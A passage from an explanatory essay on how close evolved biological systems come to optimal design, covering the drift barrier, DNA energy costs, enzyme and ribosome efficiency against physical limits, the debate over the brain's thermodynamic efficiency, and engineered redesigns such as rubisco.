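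(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

If *s* is much smaller than 1/*N*, this is close to 2*s*/(4*Ns*), or 1/(2*N*). A mutation with no effect has that same chance, because each of the 2*N* gene copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. If *s* is much larger than 1/*N* but still small, the denominator is close to 1 and the probability is about 2*s*, the figure Yudkowsky used.

In a population of 10,000, the formula gives these results:

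- With an effect of 1 in 1,000, a helpful mutation is 40 times as likely to take over as one with no effect, and a harmful mutation almost never does.
- With an effect of 1 in 10,000, a helpful mutation is about four times as likely to take over as one with no effect, and a harmful one about 7 per cent as likely.
- With an effect of 1 in 100,000, a helpful mutation is only 1.2 times as likely to take over as one with no effect, and a harmful one about 0.8 times as likely.

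The drift barrier is the point at which further improvements are too slight for selection to favour over drift. It lies at an effect of roughly 1/*N*, where *N*, for real populations, is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of drift. This is usually much smaller than the number of individuals, partly because numbers fluctuate, some individuals leave far more offspring than others, and selection acts on neighbouring genes. The historical effective population size for humans is about 10,000.

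Ten thousand flaws that each reduce fitness by one part in a million together reduce it by about 1 per cent, yet selection in a population of 10,000 is almost powerless to remove them one by one. *High Transcriptional Error Rates Vary as a Function of Gene Expression Level* notes that selection can therefore more easily favour a single change that eases a problem at many genes at once. A designer could also correct all the flaws together, but no practical breeding experiment could detect an effect of one part in a million, so the designer would need to calculate it.

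### Surplus DNA in a bacterium and an animal

Surplus DNA is an inefficiency, and biologists can roughly calculate how much energy it uses. In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, Lynch and Marinov (2015) counted how many molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, a gene uses. Michael Lynch's draft textbook chapter *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022) applies the same method to DNA that does nothing. The table uses the chapter's figures for a stretch of 1,000 letters.

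| | Bacterium | Large animal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the extra DNA per cell | 100,000 ATP | 580,000 ATP |
| Energy needed to build the cell | 3 × 10¹⁰ ATP | about 7.5 × 10¹³ ATP |
| Resulting loss of fitness | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Effective population size | about 10⁸ | 10⁴ to 10⁶ |
| Drift barrier | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The loss of fitness is the extra DNA's share of the cell's energy budget, multiplied by 0.69 to convert it into a growth rate. The barrier is one divided by the effective population size for the bacterium, and half that for the animal, which has two copies of each gene. The animal cell uses almost six times as much energy on the DNA, partly because animals wrap their DNA around proteins, but its energy budget is 2,500 times as large. In the bacterium, the loss is about 200 times the barrier, so selection removes the insertion. In the animal, the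 loss is at least a hundred times too small for selection to act on. Selection can remove useless insertions as short as ten letters from bacteria, whereas in an animal with an effective population of a million, an insertion would have to be roughly 100,000 letters long for its energy use to matter.

Critics dispute the energy accounting. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, a reply to Lynch, estimates that an average RNA letter takes 7.5 ATP to make, while Lynch's figure is about 49. Most of the difference is what Lynch calls opportunity cost, the energy a cell could have obtained by burning the raw materials instead. But the contrast between the bacterium and the animal would remain even if DNA took a seventh of the energy to make and the cell's total budget stayed the same, because the bacterium's loss would still be about 30 times the barrier and the animal's would be even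 further below it.

DNA that a cell uses takes more energy than DNA it only copies. Lynch and Marinov concluded that in animals and plants, the energy spent making RNA from useless DNA is often still too small for selection to act on, but the energy spent making protein can be large enough. An animal may therefore carry a great deal of useless DNA while making little useless protein. *The Costs of Cellular Features* also reports that in bacteria, the building blocks of the most abundant proteins take nearly 10 per cent less energy per unit to make than those of the rarest. The saving is only 1 per cent in yeast and 3 per cent in a flour beetle. The theory predicts the larger saving in bacteria, but it also predicts that yeast, with its larger populations, should save more than the beetle.

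Some apparent waste in bacteria is large. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* found that genes with no measurable benefit accounted for 31 per cent of protein production in *E. coli* growing on glucose, or about 22 per cent after allowing for genes that can substitute for one another. Drift cannot plausibly explain a burden that large in such a big population. It is more likely that many of these proteins help under other conditions, in which case a designer who removed them would make the bacteria grow faster on glucose but less able to cope with those conditions.

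If weak selection explained why some genomes are so large, species with small effective populations should generally have larger genomes. Marino, Debaecker and colleagues (2025), in *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, reported that this did not hold among animals. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* found no significant relationship after allowing for shared ancestry, although some studies of particular groups have found one. Drift also seems to push the genome architecture of bacteria and of eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) in opposite directions, as Bobay and Ochman (2017) observed.

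In the comments on *The cost of a new gene* (2015), a post on the biochemist's blog Sandwalk, Marinov answered a similar objection by arguing that weak selection does not itself make genomes grow. It gives mutation more influence, and genome size then depends on whether mutation tends to add or remove DNA. This is consistent with the evidence, but it means population size alone cannot predict how much surplus DNA a species carries.

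Biochemical activity does not prove that much of the extra DNA has a function. ENCODE, a large project to catalogue activity in the human genome, reported in 2012 that most of the genome took part in some biochemical process, but selection detectably preserves less than 15 per cent of human DNA. The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein, commenting on the same post, pointed out that the arithmetic also applies to proposed benefits. Selection could have maintained a few thousand letters as a spacer, or as a shield against damage to other DNA, only if the benefit exceeded the drift barrier. Some surplus DNA has acquired a use since it arose, so a designer could not safely delete all of it without testing.

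### Why are mutation rates not lower?

Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, but Lynch argues that selection stops making DNA copying more accurate once the remaining gains are too small for it to act on. In a sexual species, reproduction soon separates a gene that causes extra copying errors from most of the damage by moving the new mutations into individuals that lack the gene. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports Lynch's estimate that selection against such a gene therefore reflects only about one generation's worth of harm.

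On this account, species with larger effective populations should copy their DNA more accurately, and broadly they do. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that mutation rates vary a thousandfold across life and fall as effective population size rises. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern in 14 species for mutations that insert or delete DNA letters. The pattern is less clear within narrower groups such as mammals, whose effective population sizes vary less.

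However, actual mutation rates seem to be far above the drift barrier. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimated that yeast has over 3,000 times as many mutations per generation as it would at the barrier. By the same method, the fruit fly has over a hundred times as many. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions, but a 3,000-fold error would be large. Greater accuracy is also sometimes achievable. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reported that bacteria which had lost one of their main DNA repair systems quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means.

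Selection may not have lowered the mutation rate further because copying DNA more accurately takes more time or energy. If so, the mutation rate is partly a trade-off, and reducing it would not necessarily help the organism reproduce. A designer who cared more about preventing inherited disease might still accept the extra time or energy.

### Complexity without benefit

Drift can also make an organism depend on parts that it never needed before. Arlin Stoltzfus proposed this in 1999 under the name constructive neutral evolution, and Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, list many cellular features that may have arisen in this way. A simple version has three steps:

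1. A protein does its job alone. A second molecule happens to stick to it, with no effect on fitness.
2. The protein acquires a mutation that would have made it fall apart, except that the second molecule holds it together. The mutation does no harm, so it can spread by drift.
3. The protein now needs its partner, and selection removes mutations that separate them.

The cell is no fitter than before, but it now needs two parts for a job that one used to do. It is unlikely to return to one part, because many different mutations can make a protein dependent on its partner, but only a few can undo a particular dependence. As more mutations accumulate, several may have to reverse before the protein can work alone again. Michael Gray and colleagues argued in 2010 that such complexity may be irremediable.

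A pump in yeast cells is one of the best-tested examples. It includes a ring with three kinds of protein in fungi but only two in most other eukaryotes. Finnigan and colleagues reported in 2012 that the third kind arose when a gene was copied and each copy then lost the ability to fill some of the ring positions that the original could fill. When they reconstructed the ancestral protein and put it into yeast, it did the work of both descendants. Such complexity may therefore be hard for selection to undo but possible for a designer to remove, although laboratory growth tests might not reveal a small advantage of the ring with three kinds of protein. It is also unclear how common the process is. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, argued that even the possibility matters because it means selection need not be the only source of complex features.

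### How much information can selection gather?

Several theorists have tried to calculate an overall speed limit for selection in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so fixing a particular DNA letter out of four possibilities takes two bits. Selection can accumulate information only when some individuals reproduce more than others, and a species can produce only a limited number of offspring.

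Kimura in 1961 and Robert Worden in 1995 concluded that the information gained per generation cannot exceed the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies. If exactly half of each generation breeds, the limit is one bit per generation. Both treated evolution as deterministic, leaving out drift.

In a 2003 textbook, the physicist David MacKay argued that sex lets selection accumulate information much faster. Suppose that a species has 10,000 genes, each equally likely to be good or bad, and that fitness depends on the number of good ones. Individuals have 5,000 good genes on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half breed, they and their children average about 5,040 good genes, a gain of 40 in one generation. Sex also reshuffles the genes into new combinations in the children, so selection can repeat the gain. In an asexual population, the best existing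 genotype soon takes over, and further progress depends on new mutations. MacKay's maximum rate for sexual species grows with the square root of the number of genes, but it requires that genes reshuffle freely and that their effects add up. Also, a gene that is only slightly more likely to be good than bad carries less than one bit of information.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, took this into account by measuring how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be without it. They proved a general limit:

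information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *C* is the average cost of selection in bits, *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. The limit holds even when genes are linked or interact, and is about *N* times looser than the old one.

The information gained for each bit of the cost of selection depends on how strong selection is. Suppose that in an asexual population of 100, only the single carrier of a new mutation can breed. The mutation takes over in one generation, which gains log₂(100), or 6.6, bits of information at a cost of 6.6 bits. Much of this cost comes from making the mutation spread quickly rather than from making it more likely to take over eventually. Very weak selection, which only slightly raises the chance that the mutation takes over, can gain up to *N* bits for each bit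 of cost, where *N* is the population size.

With an effective population of 10,000 and a low cost of selection, humans could accumulate up to 600 bits per generation under this limit, enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and some probably changed direction. Their result is only an upper bound, but it means the one-bit limit is not a general argument against evolution.

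Selection must also protect information from new mutations. Older work estimated that a genome can maintain about 1/*μ* functional sites, where *μ* is the mutation rate per site. Chris Watkins later showed that without genetic reshuffling the limit is around ln(*N*)/*μ* bits, however strong selection is. Hledík and colleagues found that a sexual population under weak selection can maintain far more for the same cost of selection, but they did not establish a general upper limit on how much can be maintained.

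One of their simulations also shows that the drift barrier leaves out the combined effect of weak selection on many genes. It had 40 individuals with 1,000 freely reshuffling genes, and each gene had a better version that raised fitness by 1 per cent. That is below the barrier of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, so selection could not reliably fix the better version of any particular gene. Yet it maintained 0.088 bits of information per gene, which corresponds to having the better version about two-thirds of the time. This gives roughly 670 better versions across the 1,000 genes, compared with about 500 by chance alone.

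Selection can thus shape a trait through genes whose individual effects are too slight for it to control, but it still left about 330 genes in their worse version. If each of these lowered fitness by 1 per cent, however many of the others had been corrected, a designer who corrected them all would raise fitness more than twentyfold. Few real traits would keep yielding gains at that rate, because an animal can also be too tall or too cautious. Where the gains do add up, the total loss of fitness could be large even if no single gene looks like a mistake.

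## How close do evolved systems come to physical limits?

Physics can sometimes show how good the best possible design would be. Population genetics cannot, although it can show which flaws selection is likely to leave. No enzyme can act on a molecule it has not encountered, no eye can detect less than one photon, and no device can erase information without releasing some heat. These limits apply to engineers as well as to selection, so the gap between an evolved system and its limit is the most that any designer could gain on that measure.

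### Enzymes and the diffusion limit

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme and its substrate, the molecule it acts on, drift about in the cell until they collide, so the collision rate sets an upper limit on how fast the enzyme can work.

Biochemists measure an enzyme's efficiency with two numbers, *k*cat and *K*M. *k*cat is the number of reactions one enzyme molecule completes per second when it has all the substrate it can handle. *K*M is the substrate concentration at which it works at half that speed. When substrate is scarce, the number of reactions per second per enzyme molecule is *k*cat/*K*M multiplied by the substrate concentration. Diffusion limits *k*cat/*K*M to roughly 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ per second for each mole of substrate per litre.

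A few enzymes come close to the limit set by how fast substrate can reach them. The best known is triosephosphate isomerase, which helps break down sugar. The chemist Jeremy Knowles found that its speed depends only on how fast substrate arrives, and many people have since called it a perfect enzyme.

The typical enzyme works far below the diffusion limit. Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *The moderately efficient enzyme*, collected published values for several thousand enzymes and found an average catalytic efficiency (*k*cat/*K*M) of about 10⁵ M⁻¹ s⁻¹, which is 1,000 to 100,000 times lower than the limit. Suppose the limit is 10⁹ M⁻¹ s⁻¹ and the substrate's concentration is a millionth of a mole per litre. An enzyme at the limit would complete 1,000 reactions per second, while the average enzyme would complete one every ten seconds.

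Most enzymes are also slow when they have plenty of substrate. The typical turnover rate (*k*cat) is about 10 reactions per second, and around 60 per cent of values fall between 1 and 100. BioNumbers' *Boundary to enzyme turnover rate suggested by theoretical limitations* gives a ceiling of 10⁶ to 10⁷ per second, at least 100,000 times the typical rate. Some enzymes reach that range, including carbonic anhydrase, which converts carbon dioxide to bicarbonate about a million times per second.

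### Making ATP and detecting light

ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of an animal's ATP, works like a motor. Protons flow through it across a membrane and turn a rotor, and each full turn produces three molecules of ATP. The physical limit is that the ATP cannot store more usable energy than the protons release. Toyabe and colleagues (2011) tested the part of the enzyme that handles ATP by running it in reverse, so that it used ATP to turn the rotor, and applying a force against the rotation until it stalled. Near the stall, the work done in each step almost equalled the energy available from one molecule of ATP, an efficiency close to 100 per cent.

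The motor makes no ATP when it is stalled, however, so a cell has to give up some energy to produce ATP at a useful rate. The rest of the system loses more energy than the motor does. In rats at rest, perhaps a fifth of the oxygen consumed goes to replace protons that leak back across the membrane without making any ATP. An engineer could therefore save almost no energy by improving the motor, but might save some by sealing the membrane, unless the leak is useful, for example because it produces heat.

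Rods, the retinal cells used for night vision, also reach a physical limit, since a single photon can trigger one. In 1942 Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne found that people could see a faint flash when between 54 and 148 photons reached the surface of the eye. They estimated that the rods absorbed only 5 to 14 of these. The flash covered about 500 rods, so hardly any rod could have absorbed two photons, and one must have been enough. Electrical recordings from single rods later confirmed this.

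The eye as a whole does less well, since about nine-tenths of the photons in the experiment were lost before any rod absorbed them. Superconducting detectors can catch more than 90 per cent, but they work only within a few degrees of absolute zero. In the eye, heat sets off the pigment in a primate rod about once every two or three minutes, and the resulting signal looks just like a response to light. If the brain treated every such signal as light, the animal would constantly see flashes in the dark. Rods also respond slowly and stop being useful in daylight, so their sensitivity is part of a trade-off.

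### The energy cost of computation in cells

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Before erasure, a bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the number of possible states of the device and its surroundings fall overall, so the surroundings must gain states, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is:

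energy per bit erased = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, Landauer's bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It applies only to erasure, so a computation that keeps enough information to run backwards can in principle use less energy.

In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life*, Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) applied a general form of the bound to protein synthesis. A ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, selects one of 20 kinds of amino acid for each position in the chain. If all 20 are equally common, each selection takes at least *kT* ln 20 of energy. The cell uses four molecules of ATP per amino acid. DNA has four letters, so the minimum for copying one letter is *kT* ln 4, and the cell uses about 12 molecules of ATP.

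For comparison, Nvidia rates its B200 AI chip, introduced in 2024, at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second for 1,000 watts. The minimum in the table assumes that each operation erases two eight-bit inputs, or 16 bits.

| Operation | Minimum (joules) | Actual (joules) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one amino acid to a protein | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 26 |
| Copying one DNA letter | 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 165 |
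| One eight-bit operation on a B200 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ | about 5 million |

Kempes and colleagues used an older figure for supercomputers, 5.27 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit operation, which is about 180 million times Landauer's bound. Chips have since improved, but the ribosome is still far closer to its minimum energy use. It is also far more specialised, since it can only string amino acids together. A B200 chip performs millions of billions of operations a second.

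The estimate that the ribosome uses 26 times the minimum energy depends on how one defines the task. The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of amino acids in equal numbers and ignores the work of taking them out of solution and joining them into a chain. Treating every amino acid as distinguishable from every other raises the minimum by about 60 per cent, which brings the ribosome closer to it. The ribosome also has to form chemical bonds, and it uses some energy to avoid errors. Any other machine that made proteins would need to do this work too, so the room for improvement is probably smaller than 26-fold.

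### Does stronger selection bring a system closer to its limit?

If natural selection shapes how fast enzymes work, the enzymes that matter most to an organism should be the fastest. Bar-Even and colleagues found some evidence of this. Enzymes in the central pathways that process sugar for energy complete about 79 reactions per second, according to BioNumbers, compared with about 2.5 for enzymes in secondary metabolism. Secondary metabolism makes substances such as pigments and toxins, which a cell can often grow without.

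Speeding up even an important enzyme soon brings the cell little benefit. Suppose that one enzyme accounts for 1 per cent of the time a cell takes to grow and divide. Making it ten times faster saves 0.9 per cent of that time. Another tenfold improvement saves 0.09 per cent, and a third saves 0.009 per cent, which is about the drift barrier for a population of 10,000. An enzyme could therefore stop improving while it is still thousands of times slower than physics allows, and a designer who closed the gap would gain almost nothing. Knowles similarly pointed out, when discussing his perfect enzyme, that most enzymes belong to pathways that already meet the cell's needs at less than the maximum rate.

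An enzyme's speed depends on the chemistry of its reaction as well as on selection. The enzymes immediately before and after triosephosphate isomerase handle much the same flow of material, yet they are far from the diffusion limit, because some reactions are harder to speed up than others. Rubisco, which captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis, is slow even though it handles an enormous flow. Juretić and Bruvo Mađarić (2026), in *Enzyme Catalytic Parameters and Evolution Across the Dissipation Plane*, point to evidence that an enzyme's speed and efficiency are also linked to how much energy the reaction dissipates. If so, an engineer may not be able to improve each of them separately.

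Kempes and colleagues found that yeast, mammalian cells and the largest bacteria all use about as much energy per amino acid in protein synthesis as the ribosome itself needs. Mammalian cells therefore build proteins about as efficiently as these bacteria, although selection is more effective in bacteria. Their ribosomes descend from a common ancestor, and selection has not since reduced the requirement below four molecules of ATP per amino acid, even in large populations.

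The smallest bacteria spend more than ten times as much energy for each amino acid that ends up in a new cell, because most of their protein synthesis goes to replacing damaged proteins. Kempes and colleagues also warn that the ribosome's efficiency does not prove that selection favoured efficiency, since most chemical processes that could do the job might use a similar amount of energy.

### The argument over the brain

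Researchers disagree much more about whether the human brain is near a physical limit. The question attracted attention partly because machines may have a lot of room to surpass the brain if it wastes nearly all its energy.

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that there is little waste. His calculation of the brain's minimum energy use has three main steps:

- Landauer's bound of about 0.018 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single particles) is too low for a practical computer, because heat would constantly flip the bits. A switch needs about 0.1 electronvolts to work with frequent errors and about 1 to work reliably.
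- A signal in a wire or nerve fibre has to spend that energy again for roughly every nanometre it travels. For all the wiring in the brain, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
- A synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, does something like a multiplication with eight bits of precision. Doing this with a varying electrical signal takes about 100,000 charged particles. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ such operations per second, the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt.

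Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within a factor of about ten of the limit for its size. He also compares the brain with graphics chips, which he thought could perform a similar number of operations but needed about 30 times as much power.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, estimated in 2021 that the brain's computation was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, in a passage Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. The two argued in Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. Yudkowsky said that a single nerve signal crossing a synapse involves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of ions, all of which the cell must then pump back. He could not see how such a process could be even within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell replied that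 the synapse also stores a connection strength, adjusts it during learning and amplifies the signal, and that it needs many particles to respond precisely. Yudkowsky did not accept this, and another participant, spxtr, thought Cannell had never addressed Yudkowsky's point.

A rough calculation shows why Yudkowsky's and Cannell's estimates are so far apart. The physicist Jared Kaplan discussed the brain's limit in an interview with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. At Landauer's bound, 20 watts would allow at most about 10²² bit erasures per second. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second and each needs to erase only 16 bits, it uses about 600,000 times the minimum energy, close to Yudkowsky's figure. Cannell's gap is much smaller because his minimum includes 100,000 particles per operation and energy for every nanometre of wiring. They therefore disagree mainly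 about whether any computer would have to use that extra energy.

### Criticisms from the prize contest

Several entrants argued that it would not. DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objected to all three steps. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a device can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Nothing in physics requires a multiplication to use a varying signal, and a digital multiplication could use less than 0.32 electronvolts, where Cannell allowed about 6,000. Moving information also requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

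Cannell replied that he had meant the limit for conventional computers, which cannot recover this energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. This concession is significant because a limit on conventional computers is a claim about what engineers can build. It may still be true, but the laws of thermodynamics do not guarantee it.

Other entrants thought that even conventional wires could waste less energy. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry information down a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about (500/0.7)², or 500,000, times as much as they need to. Byrnes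 described several ways to reduce this loss, such as tiny devices that raise the voltage just before each transistor, but he did not expect any of them to reach commercial chips soon.

A calculation about an ordinary product was more direct. Cannell's model implied that a wire must lose around 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) for each bit and each millimetre. One entrant worked out the loss in a particular 100-metre coaxial cable. If one watt goes in, 0.906 watts become heat, and the cable could in theory carry about 160 billion bits per second. That gives:

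0.906 / (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵ millimetres) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre

This is less than a hundredth of the supposed minimum, so Cannell's figure is not a physical limit on wires in general. But the cable is too thick to fit into a chip or a skull, so the example does not prove that brains could have better wiring.

Gietelink Oldenziel announced the winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but he now thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid, though he still found much of the discussion of design trade-offs sensible. The prizes are weak evidence about who was right, because he described himself as a layman and judged entries by how much they added to the debate. The cable calculation is stronger evidence because anyone can check it.

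In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist who was not part of the contest, also said the brain is very unlikely to be near Landauer's bound. He noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits, and that people have built very specialised devices that get close to the bound.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy than Computation in the Human Cortex*, estimated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses only about 0.1 watts for computation, by which they mean combining incoming signals within neurons, and about 3.5 watts for sending signals between neurons. They also found that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the minimum possible energy. Their results support Cannell's emphasis on wiring but not his claim that the brain is near a fundamental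 limit. They also suggest that a designer should look first at communication, because halving the energy spent on it would save almost half of what the cortex spends on these two tasks, while making computation perfectly efficient would save less than 3 per cent.

### Speed and the quality of the algorithm

Brains can also be judged on speed, not just energy per operation, and Cannell accepts that the brain is very slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres per second. Computer chips run at around a billion cycles per second, and signals in their wires travel at roughly half the speed of light. The brain is about a million times slower on both measures.

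Cannell thinks the brain's slowness is a sensible use of limited energy. Power rises in proportion to speed, so by his estimate a brain that ran 1,000 times faster would need about 10,000 watts and would be very hard to cool. On 10 watts, an animal can run a small, fast network or a large, slow one, and the large one can store more information. This is a plausible reason for animals to have slow brains, but it doesn't apply to a machine supplied by a power station.

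Human behaviour is slower still, conveying only about 10 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes per second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly predictable. The senses meanwhile take in around a billion bits per second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10 bits per second gives 2 joules for each bit of behaviour, or about 10²¹ times Landauer's bound. This ratio depends heavily on what one counts as the output, and it is not a fair measure of waste, because the brain does a great deal of work to choose those 10 bits well. Zheng and Meister suggest that 10 bits per second was enough for survival because human ancestors lived in a world that changed slowly.

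A brain could also perform each operation efficiently and still use far more operations than a task needs. A brain that takes three minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers uses about 3,600 joules, while a computer chip can do the multiplication itself with less than a millionth of a joule. Mental arithmetic is an extreme case, since people did not evolve to do it, and *Brain Efficiency* does not directly assess how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks. Cannell argued elsewhere that selection had as long to improve the brain's learning methods as its hardware, and so probably improved both. Yudkowsky thinks the brain's software is less than 1 per cent as efficient as it could be. Neither has a measurement that settles this, because nobody yet knows the minimum number of operations that general reasoning requires.

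### Choosing the constraints

The brain debate also shows that almost anything can look optimal under enough constraints. Cannell's conclusion applies to a computer that runs on about 10 watts, cannot recover the energy in its bits, has the brain's size and wiring layout, and does whatever computation the brain's synapses do. Each condition removes some alternatives that might have done better. One critic in the prize thread pointed out that a single switch on a chip from the 1980s might also be close to the limit for a switch of that kind. Engineers replaced it with a smaller switch rather than bringing it nearer to that limit.

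The same critic objected to treating everything a synapse does as useful computation. Simulating the particles in a jar of gas might take 10¹⁵ operations per second, but the gas is not doing that much useful computation. Similarly, a computer might need 10¹⁵ operations per second to simulate every synapse in a brain, but far fewer to think equally well. Cannell answered that people rate computer chips by their operations per second without asking whether a given program uses them well. That is a reasonable way to compare hardware, but it cannot show that a designed system would need as many operations as the brain to think equally well.

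Some constraints on natural selection don't apply to a designer. An animal has to find food for its brain, carry the brain around and cool it with blood, whereas a data centre has a power line and chilled water. Another participant in the thread said that the electricity for a machine that matched a human brain but used 1,000 times as much power would still cost less per hour than a worker on the minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost 3 dollars an hour. Cannell replied that energy efficiency matters much more for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

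## What happened when engineers redesigned evolved systems?

Bostrom and Sandberg first asked in 2009 why a helpful change to the human body would not already have evolved, a question Bostrom and colleagues call the "evolutionary optimality challenge". A proposed change may be worth trying if there is a good answer, but it probably has a hidden drawback if there is none. For example, mice engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. The challenge was meant for human enhancement, but engineers have altered many other evolved systems, so there is now some evidence about how well it predicts success.

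### Three answers to the challenge

One good explanation for why evolution has not already made an improvement is that conditions have changed, so a trade-off that suited human ancestors no longer suits people today. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce and a large head made birth dangerous, a bigger brain could do more harm than good. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced both problems, so the explanation would apply to a treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy. It might not apply to a drug that reduced the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what people would lose.

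Another answer is evolutionary incapacity. Living cells cannot build a skeleton from some materials, such as titanium. Some traits could evolve only through intermediate steps that reduce fitness, and others have not had time to spread. Only about 35 per cent of adults can digest the sugar in milk, because selection for this ability began just 5,000 to 10,000 years ago. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this answer works only if evolution could not produce the benefit itself, not just the engineer's way of providing it. If bone could have become just as strong without titanium, the lack of titanium does not explain why skeletons are not stronger.

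The remaining answer is value discordance, which means that people want something other than to have as many descendants as possible. Contraceptives are the clearest example. People never evolved a way to switch off their own fertility because those who used it would have left fewer descendants.

An answer is easy to find once the result of an experiment is known, so the challenge is a real test only if the three answers predict different results. If a trade-off has changed, the new design should do better in the new conditions and worse in the old ones. If evolution could not have found the design, organisms with it should reproduce better even in the old conditions. If the designer values something other than reproductive success, organisms with the design may reproduce less well in all conditions and still be what the designer wanted.

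The human appendix, a narrow pouch on the large intestine, easily becomes infected, and before surgery and antibiotics the infection often killed young people. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the appendix is stuck at a local optimum. A smaller appendix seems to be more prone to infection, so a lineage that shrank it gradually would have to pass through a more dangerous stage, while a surgeon can remove it in one step.

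This explanation assumes that human ancestors would have been better off without an appendix, which is uncertain. The appendix has some immune function and may shelter useful gut bacteria. Smith and colleagues estimated in 2013 that mammals had evolved an appendix at least 32 times and lost it fewer than seven times, which would be strange if it were mainly a liability. Appendicitis also seems to have been rare before industrialisation. If so, a changed trade-off is the better answer, because clean water has reduced the benefits of the appendix while the danger has grown. Under either answer, removal could help people now, but the two differ on whether it would have helped people 50,000 years ago.

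### Is rubisco already close to the best possible?

The enzyme rubisco is a harder test, because engineers have been trying to improve it for decades. Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria use it to capture around 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year by attaching carbon dioxide to a sugar. But rubisco sometimes attaches oxygen instead, which produces a compound that the plant must use energy to recycle.

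How often this happens depends on the enzyme's specificity, *S*, and on how much of each gas surrounds it:

CO₂ reactions / O₂ reactions = *S* × (CO₂ concentration / O₂ concentration)

Most plants, including wheat, rice and potatoes, are C3 plants, whose rubisco has an average *S* of about 90. Water in contact with air holds roughly 25 times as much oxygen as carbon dioxide, so rubisco captures carbon dioxide about 3.6 times (90/25) as often as oxygen. About 22 per cent of its reactions therefore capture oxygen by mistake.

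A lack of time cannot explain this. Rubisco is about 3.5 billion years old, and although it arose when there was almost no oxygen in the air, oxygen began to accumulate about a billion years later. Tcherkez, Farquhar and Andrews (2006), in *Despite slow catalysis and confused substrate specificity*, argued instead that rubisco faces a trade-off between speed and specificity. Their argument has three steps:

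1. Carbon dioxide is a small molecule with no distinctive features for an enzyme to bind. Rubisco can tell it from oxygen only during the reaction itself, at the transition state, the brief arrangement of atoms between the starting materials and the product.
2. The more closely this arrangement resembles the product, the more it differs from the corresponding arrangement for oxygen. A rubisco that stabilises a product-like arrangement is therefore more specific.
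3. Such an enzyme also holds the product of this step very tightly, and so takes longer to split it and release the final products.

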